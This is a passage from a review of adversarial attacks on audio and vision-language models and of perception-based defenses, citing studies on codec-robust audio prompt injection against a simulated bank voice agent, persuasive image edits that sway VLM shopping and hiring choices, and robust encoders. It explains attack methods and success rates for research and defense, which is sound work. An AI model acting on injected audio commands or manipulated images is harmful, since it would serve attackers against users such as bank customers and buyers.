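Roh, Monteuuis and colleagues (2026), in *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs*, created attacks by searching for changes to a recording's internal representation in EnCodec, an audio codec, instead of changing the sound wave directly. One test simulated calls to a bank's voice agent, and an attack counted as successful only if the model's output contained the attacker's exact words. After Opus compression at 64 to 192 kilobits per second, 80–88% of attacks succeeded. Equally loud changes made directly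 to the sound wave, also prepared for Opus, succeeded at most 26% of the time.

The attack also succeeded 74–90% of the time with MP3, which the search had not included. AAC reduced success to 2% on this model but only to 54–66% on a newer one, so an operator can't rely on a format without testing it on the model in use.

This happens because EnCodec's decoder, which is trained to reproduce what people hear, gives an attacker signals that other codecs will also keep. Even random changes to its internal representation put more than 90% of their energy below 4 kilohertz, where codecs preserve sound most faithfully. Roh and colleagues conclude that compression is better understood as an attack surface than as a defense.

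These perturbations were probably audible, since they had about a quarter of the speech's energy. But audible changes need not sound like an attack. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (2026) shapes its perturbations to resemble natural reverberation, so a listener who notices them may assume the speaker was in an echoing room.

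## Which influences on machines people also perceive

Forcing attackers to make their changes visible protects people only if those changes don't sway people too. A perceptual filter also assumes that models don't need what people don't see. Experiments on models and people show that neither assumption fully holds, although faint changes affect models far more than they affect people.

### Useful patterns that people can't see

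Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that models are easy to attack partly because they learn faint patterns that really do predict the right answer. They call any number computed from an image a feature, such as a measure of how furry the picture looks. Suppose there are two classes, labeled y = +1 and y = −1, and each feature f has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

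E[ y · f(x) ] > 0

It is robust if this still holds after an attacker makes the most damaging allowed change δ to every image:

E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

Useful features that fail the second test are called non-robust.

A feature can be both accurate and fragile. For example, suppose two fabrics differ only in a faint checkerboard weave. In a block of 64 pixels, the first fabric makes half of the pixels 2 levels brighter and the other half 2 levels darker, and the second does the reverse. Random variation of about 8 levels per pixel hides the weave, so a single pixel identifies the fabric only 60% of the time. But a model that combines all 64 pixels reduces the random variation to 1 level and is right 98% of the time. The first formula gives this feature a value of 0.89.

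An attacker who changes each pixel by 4 levels can reverse the weave, which turns 0.89 into −0.89 and makes the model wrong 98% of the time. JPEG at quality 50 would erase nearly all of the weave with or without the attack, which would stop the attacker but also leave the model little better than guessing.

Ordinary training rewards a model for using any pattern that improves accuracy, whether or not people can see it. To test whether real photographs contain useful non-robust features, Ilyas and colleagues built training sets that looked mislabeled. For example, they altered a photo of a dog slightly until a standard model classified it as a cat, and labeled it "cat". They trained a new classifier on such pictures and tested it on ordinary photos with correct labels. The table shows its accuracy on CIFAR-10 and on nine groups of animals from ImageNet.

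| Training images | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet animals |
|---|---|---|
| Original photos with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed towards a random class and relabeled to match | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed towards a fixed wrong class and relabeled to match | 43.7% | 64.4% |

If every dog in the training set is labeled "cat", a classifier that learns from the visible content will call real dogs cats. The new classifier in the last row still got 43.7% of CIFAR-10 images right, against 10% for guessing, so the perturbations must have contained information that also applies to unaltered photos.

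Ilyas and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, rebuilding the training photos to contain mainly the features used by an adversarially trained network. Ordinary training on these photos produced a classifier with substantial resistance to attack.

### Replies to the experiment

In *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019), one of the replies published the same year, Gabriel Goh suggested that the perturbations might also contain faint traces of ordinary, robust features. In the version with random target classes, he attributed at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy to these traces. Such traces can't easily explain the results of the version with fixed classes, where robust features point to the wrong answer.

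Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed perturbations that fool one particular classifier without using any general property of the data. These perturbations don't transfer to other networks, and a new classifier can't learn anything useful from them. Ilyas and colleagues accept this result and claim only that non-robust features are one reason classifiers can be fooled. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, they add that a dataset can contain such features without every model learning them.

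Later papers continued the dispute. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes attacks that use non-robust features from attacks that use "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots of one set of model weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful non-robust features are, arguing that truly useful ones should also help a model learn good general representations of images. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many non-robust features respond to small parts of things people recognize, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers.

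These explanations imply different effects for a codec. Removing a perturbation that exploits a blind spot need not reduce accuracy, but removing a faint pattern that the model uses as evidence lowers accuracy on clean images, even if they look unchanged. Retraining can make up for this where visible content contains the same information, as it did for the speech recognizer trained on audible sound. Whiskers are harder to handle because a codec has to preserve them for human viewers, and an attacker can then make them slightly stronger or weaker.

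### Do faint perturbations affect people?

Researchers can't use gradients to attack human vision, but they can show people perturbations built for networks. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, showed photos to 38 people for 63 to 71 milliseconds each, followed by a flickering pattern that cut off further processing. Participants chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. The perturbations were visible, changing color values by 32 levels. The researchers had optimized them on ten networks, some with an added layer that imitated the blur of the eye.

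As a control, the researchers turned each perturbation upside down before adding it to the photo. This keeps the amount and texture of the noise but destroys its effect on networks. People's error rate was about 4 to 9 percentage points higher with the upright perturbations than with the inverted ones (a standardized effect size of 0.66).

A second test checked whether the perturbations pushed people towards a particular answer. Participants saw a picture that belonged to neither class, such as an airplane, perturbed by 40 levels towards one of the two available answers. They chose that answer significantly more often than chance for all three pairs of classes. However, the bias was significant only among their faster responses.

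Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, removed the time limit. They first repeated the cat-and-dog test with 50 people, who made errors on 13.5% of pictures with the upright perturbation and 8.9% with the inverted one. They acknowledge that the upright version may have covered details people needed, so part of the earlier effect may not show shared sensitivity.

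Their main experiments avoided this problem by comparing two versions of the same picture. In one, 389 people saw pairs such as two copies of an omelet photo, one perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". They had unlimited time to choose the more cat-like copy. In other rounds they had to choose the more truck-like one, so a general preference for the cleaner copy could not produce the result.

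With perturbations of 2 levels, people chose the copy that the networks would choose 52% of the time, against 50% for guessing. A network that the researchers had not used to build the perturbations chose that copy 85.3% of the time. Averaged over limits from 2 to 16 levels, people's bias toward that copy was 5 to 7 points. When people only had to say what a single picture showed, they made few errors even at 16 levels.

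By the strict definition, some of these perturbations are not machine-only, because they slightly change human judgments. But a shift of 2 points is much smaller than the 63 points in Seip and Hein's webshop attack. The omelet question also has no right answer, so weak influences can affect the response. Choosing between five equally suitable shirts is somewhat similar, though these experiments did not test purchases.

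The result also shows a gap in codec design. JPEG's step sizes are based on tests of whether people could detect a pattern, but a pattern too faint to detect reliably might still slightly bias a choice. A codec could therefore remove a pattern that influences people without their noticing it.

The evidence for shared perception is mixed. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019), people could often guess which label a machine would give to an adversarial image, even when the image looked like television static. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) found that this agreement was weak, varied greatly between people and images, and fell almost to chance when they controlled for the choice of images and answers. Participants had apparently guessed from superficial clues such as color. Guessing a machine's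 label also differs from being influenced by a perturbation, so these studies bear only indirectly on the omelet experiment.

### Perturbations from robust models

Perturbations affect people much more when they are generated with a network that is hard to fool. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) compared perturbations generated with an ordinary ResNet-50 to ones generated with adversarially trained versions of the same network. Participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose among nine kinds of animal.

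The researchers limited the total size of a perturbation instead of the largest change to any color value. Their main limit corresponds to a typical change of about 20 levels, so these perturbations were not faint in the sense used for the webshop attack. At this size, perturbations from the ordinary network hardly affected people's answers, but those from a robust network changed about 90% of them. When the researchers aimed for a particular wrong animal, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance.

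The short viewing time does not seem to explain the effect, which was much the same from 100 to 800 milliseconds. Changes of the same size made by blending in part of another animal's photo left people choosing the target animal at the baseline rate.

Adversarial training therefore seems to shift a model's weak points towards changes that also look meaningful to people. To make a robust network classify an image as a cat, an attacker has to change it into something that people also tend to see as a cat. This is close to what the speech researchers wanted, which was for a successful attack to be audible as the attacker's command. The match is incomplete, since a perturbation had to be about twice as strong to disrupt people as much as the robust network.

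### Edits that persuade both people and models

The edited product photos in *Visual Persuasion* are at the other end of the scale, since people can see every change. Cherep and colleagues tested nine VLMs on 100 images for each of four tasks: buying products, choosing houses, booking hotels and screening job candidates. An image generator first edited each picture once to make it more appealing. A search then revised the editing instructions over many rounds, using choices or feedback from another model, Gemini 3 Flash.

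A single edit raised a VLM's probability of choosing the picture by roughly 20 to 40 percentage points, and the search often added another 10 to 30. Typical changes included warm lighting and plants in hotels, twilight skies and tidier gardens for houses, business clothes for job candidates, and scenes of people using a product.

People responded in the same direction. In paired comparisons, where 50% means no preference, the 154 participants chose the original pictures about 30% of the time. They chose pictures with a single edit 56–62% of the time and optimized pictures 62–68% of the time, depending on the search method. The improvement from optimization over a single edit was statistically significant for only one of the three methods.

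The difference between people and models was clearer when the researchers compared the three methods' final pictures with each other. VisualTextGrad (VTG) revises the instructions according to written criticism. VisualFeedbackDescent (VFD) keeps a new edit only if it beats the current best picture. Competitive Visual Prompt Optimization (CVPO) has a panel of model judges choose between two competing versions. The table shows how often each method's picture won.

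| Method | Qwen3-VL 235B | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VTG | 13% | 21% | 31% | 51% |
| VFD | 60% | 63% | 60% | 48% |
| CVPO | 77% | 67% | 59% | 52% |

People had almost no preference between the methods, while all nine models strongly disfavored VTG's pictures. The human study was too small to detect slight preferences, but it would very likely have detected gaps as large as the models'. Methods that select edits based on a model's choices therefore seem to find some visual preferences that people don't share, even though people can see the edits.

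Some of the influence may also be reasonable. Cherep and colleagues allowed changes to minor amenities, and a traveler may have good reason to prefer a hotel room with better furniture. If the real room doesn't have that furniture, the problem is that the picture is false, and it would mislead a human customer too.

### Why a codec preserves the edits

Codecs should not be expected to undo visible edits to a photo, because they are designed to preserve visible content. A codec receives only the edited photo, so it cannot distinguish a living room added behind a lamp from one that was really there.

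Stronger compression would not help much. A new background or a twilight sky changes large areas by many brightness levels, and JPEG discards such broad differences last. Removing these edits would not help a learned codec produce realistic images either, since a well-edited photo already looks natural. A filter that changed every twilight sky to daylight would also falsify a photo that an honest seller had taken at twilight.

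Cherep and colleagues tried a different filter, which they call image normalization. Before the VLM chooses between two pictures, an image generator redraws both to even out differences that don't matter to the task. Three rounds brought the choice probabilities closer together than one round did, but the optimized pictures kept some advantage. The VLMs' choices also became less consistent when the pictures switched places. Normalization reduced people's preference for the optimized pictures too.

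This method, unlike a codec, requires a judgment about what matters. The background of a photo is irrelevant to the quality of a lamp, but the view from a window may be a good reason to choose a hotel. When redrawing the image, the generator may also change a detail the buyer needs, as described earlier for purified screenshots.

### Imitating the eye in the model

A perceptual filter limits what the model receives without changing the model. The alternative is to build or train the model to depend more on the visual information people use. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) tried this in *Ensemble everything everywhere* by imitating how people look at objects. Human eyes make tiny involuntary movements, and their resolution drops away from the center of view, so the brain receives many slightly different versions of the same object.

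Their classifier therefore receives copies of each picture at four resolutions, from 32×32 down to 4×4 pixels, with random noise, small shifts and changes in color and contrast. It also combines the predictions of several layers of the network, using a rule called CrossMax that stops one very confident layer from dominating. They combine layers because an attack that makes the final layer classify a dog as a car often leaves earlier layers still classifying it as a dog.

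Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported that their model, without adversarial training, had about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, under attacks with a budget of 8/255. Attacks on the model also produced changes that people could interpret, such as recognizable parts of the target object. Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed that a model whose adversarial images usually make sense to people will also be robust.

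In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the model with the published code and attacked 100 test images from each collection. From the fourth row onward, each attack builds on the one in the row above.

| Attack at 8/255 | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack, a standard test suite | 61.8% | 47.9% |
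| Gradient search with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Search on a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradients averaged over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps, more draws and a different objective | 11.3% | 13.8% |

CrossMax and the random changes had masked the gradients, but the attacks' changes to the picture still looked meaningful in many cases. Attacks on robust models are often interpretable, as Gaziv and colleagues' results illustrate, but an interpretable attack does not prove that a model is robust.

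Fort discovered that a bug in an earlier version of the re-evaluation allowed perturbations up to ten times the stated budget. Zhang and colleagues corrected the attack and now recommend saving the attacked images and checking them with a separate program.

### Matching the frequencies people use

Another approach would be to tune a model to the spatial frequencies that people rely on. Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, measured which frequencies 14 people and 76 networks use to recognize objects. They added noise from one narrow frequency band at a time to gray, low-contrast photos and recorded how much noise was needed to reduce accuracy to 50% on a 16-class test. A band matters for recognition if a little noise in it causes many errors.

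People relied on a band one octave wide, with its highest frequency twice its lowest. The networks' bands were 2.3 to 6 octaves wide, with the highest frequency 5 to 63 times the lowest. Noise outside the human band could therefore impair a network while people still recognized the object.

People can see patterns well outside the one-octave band they mainly use to recognize an object. A codec tries to preserve what people can see, so it passes a good deal that they hardly use for recognition. A filter limited to that band would be stricter, but an agent could not use it for everything on a page, because small print and large pictures require different frequencies.

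Subramanian and colleagues suggest that networks with narrower bands might be more robust, but in their data, stronger adversarial training made a network harder to attack while widening its band further. The same kind of training makes perturbations more meaningful to people, so it can make a model more human-like in that respect but less so in the width of its band. A network designed from the start to use a narrow band might still be more robust, but the study did not test one.

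### Robust encoders in vision-language models

Adversarial training has the best record of these approaches, and researchers have begun to use it in VLMs. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) gave LLaVA-1.5 different vision encoders and retrained the rest of the model to work with each one. The table shows accuracy on general questions about photos (OKVQA) and on questions about writing in photos (TextVQA), with 500 images each. The attacker knew the whole model and had a budget of 8/255, and any wrong answer counted as a success.

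| Vision encoder | General, no attack | General, attacked | Reading, no attack | Reading, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CLIP | 56.3% | 0% | 42.9% | 0% |
| FARE, CLIP fine-tuned on attacked images | 52.4% | 8.1% | 31.0% | 5.7% |
| ViT-B/16, adversarially trained on ImageNet only | 45.0% | 8.2% | 9.8% | 1.2% |
| AdvXLCLIP-H, adversarially trained on web images with text | 54.9% | 26.9% | 42.3% | 17.8% |

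The last encoder lost almost no performance on clean images, even for reading. That is a better tradeoff than most filters achieved on text, although the comparison is loose because the models and attacks differ. The encoder trained only on ImageNet could barely read text, much as diffusion purifiers trained on ImageNet photographs damaged small print. Which details a robust encoder learns to ignore depends on which ones were useful in its training data.

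Some of the gain may come from size, because AdvXLCLIP-H is larger than CLIP. A CLIP-sized version scored 39.0% on clean reading questions and 16.4% under attack, still far ahead of the fine-tuned CLIP. FARE keeps its encoder's output close to the original so that it fits existing VLMs without retraining, and Malik and colleagues argue that this requirement limits its robustness.

Training the complete VLM on attacked images helped only when the encoder was already robust. With standard CLIP, average accuracy on clean questions fell from 54.5% to 36.5%, and accuracy under the strongest attack stayed at zero. With the robust encoder that is the same size as CLIP, the same kind of training raised average accuracy under attack from 25.9% to 30.2% but lowered clean accuracy from 51.9% to 49.4%.

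Malik and colleagues also tested a simple filter that added random noise to each image before a standard VLM processed it. The filter raised accuracy under attack from near zero to about the level of the robust models, even when the attacker averaged over random noise during the search. But they say it does not protect against attackers who know everything about the system and adapt fully to it.

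They measured how similar the encoder's description of an attacked image was to its description of the clean one, using a score with a maximum of 1. With the standard encoder, noise raised the score from 0.53 to 0.71, undoing part of the damage. With the robust encoder and adversarial training, the score was about 0.95 with or without noise, because the attack had hardly changed the description. This may help explain why a learned codec added no protection to classifiers that were already robust.

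An operator who rents a closed model can't replace its encoder, and 17.8% accuracy on attacked text is far too low for an agent that compares prices. Robust encoders also don't solve visible edits. Training makes them resistant to small pixel changes, up to 4/255 in this study, but a photo of a house at twilight differs from one of the same house at noon by far more than that.
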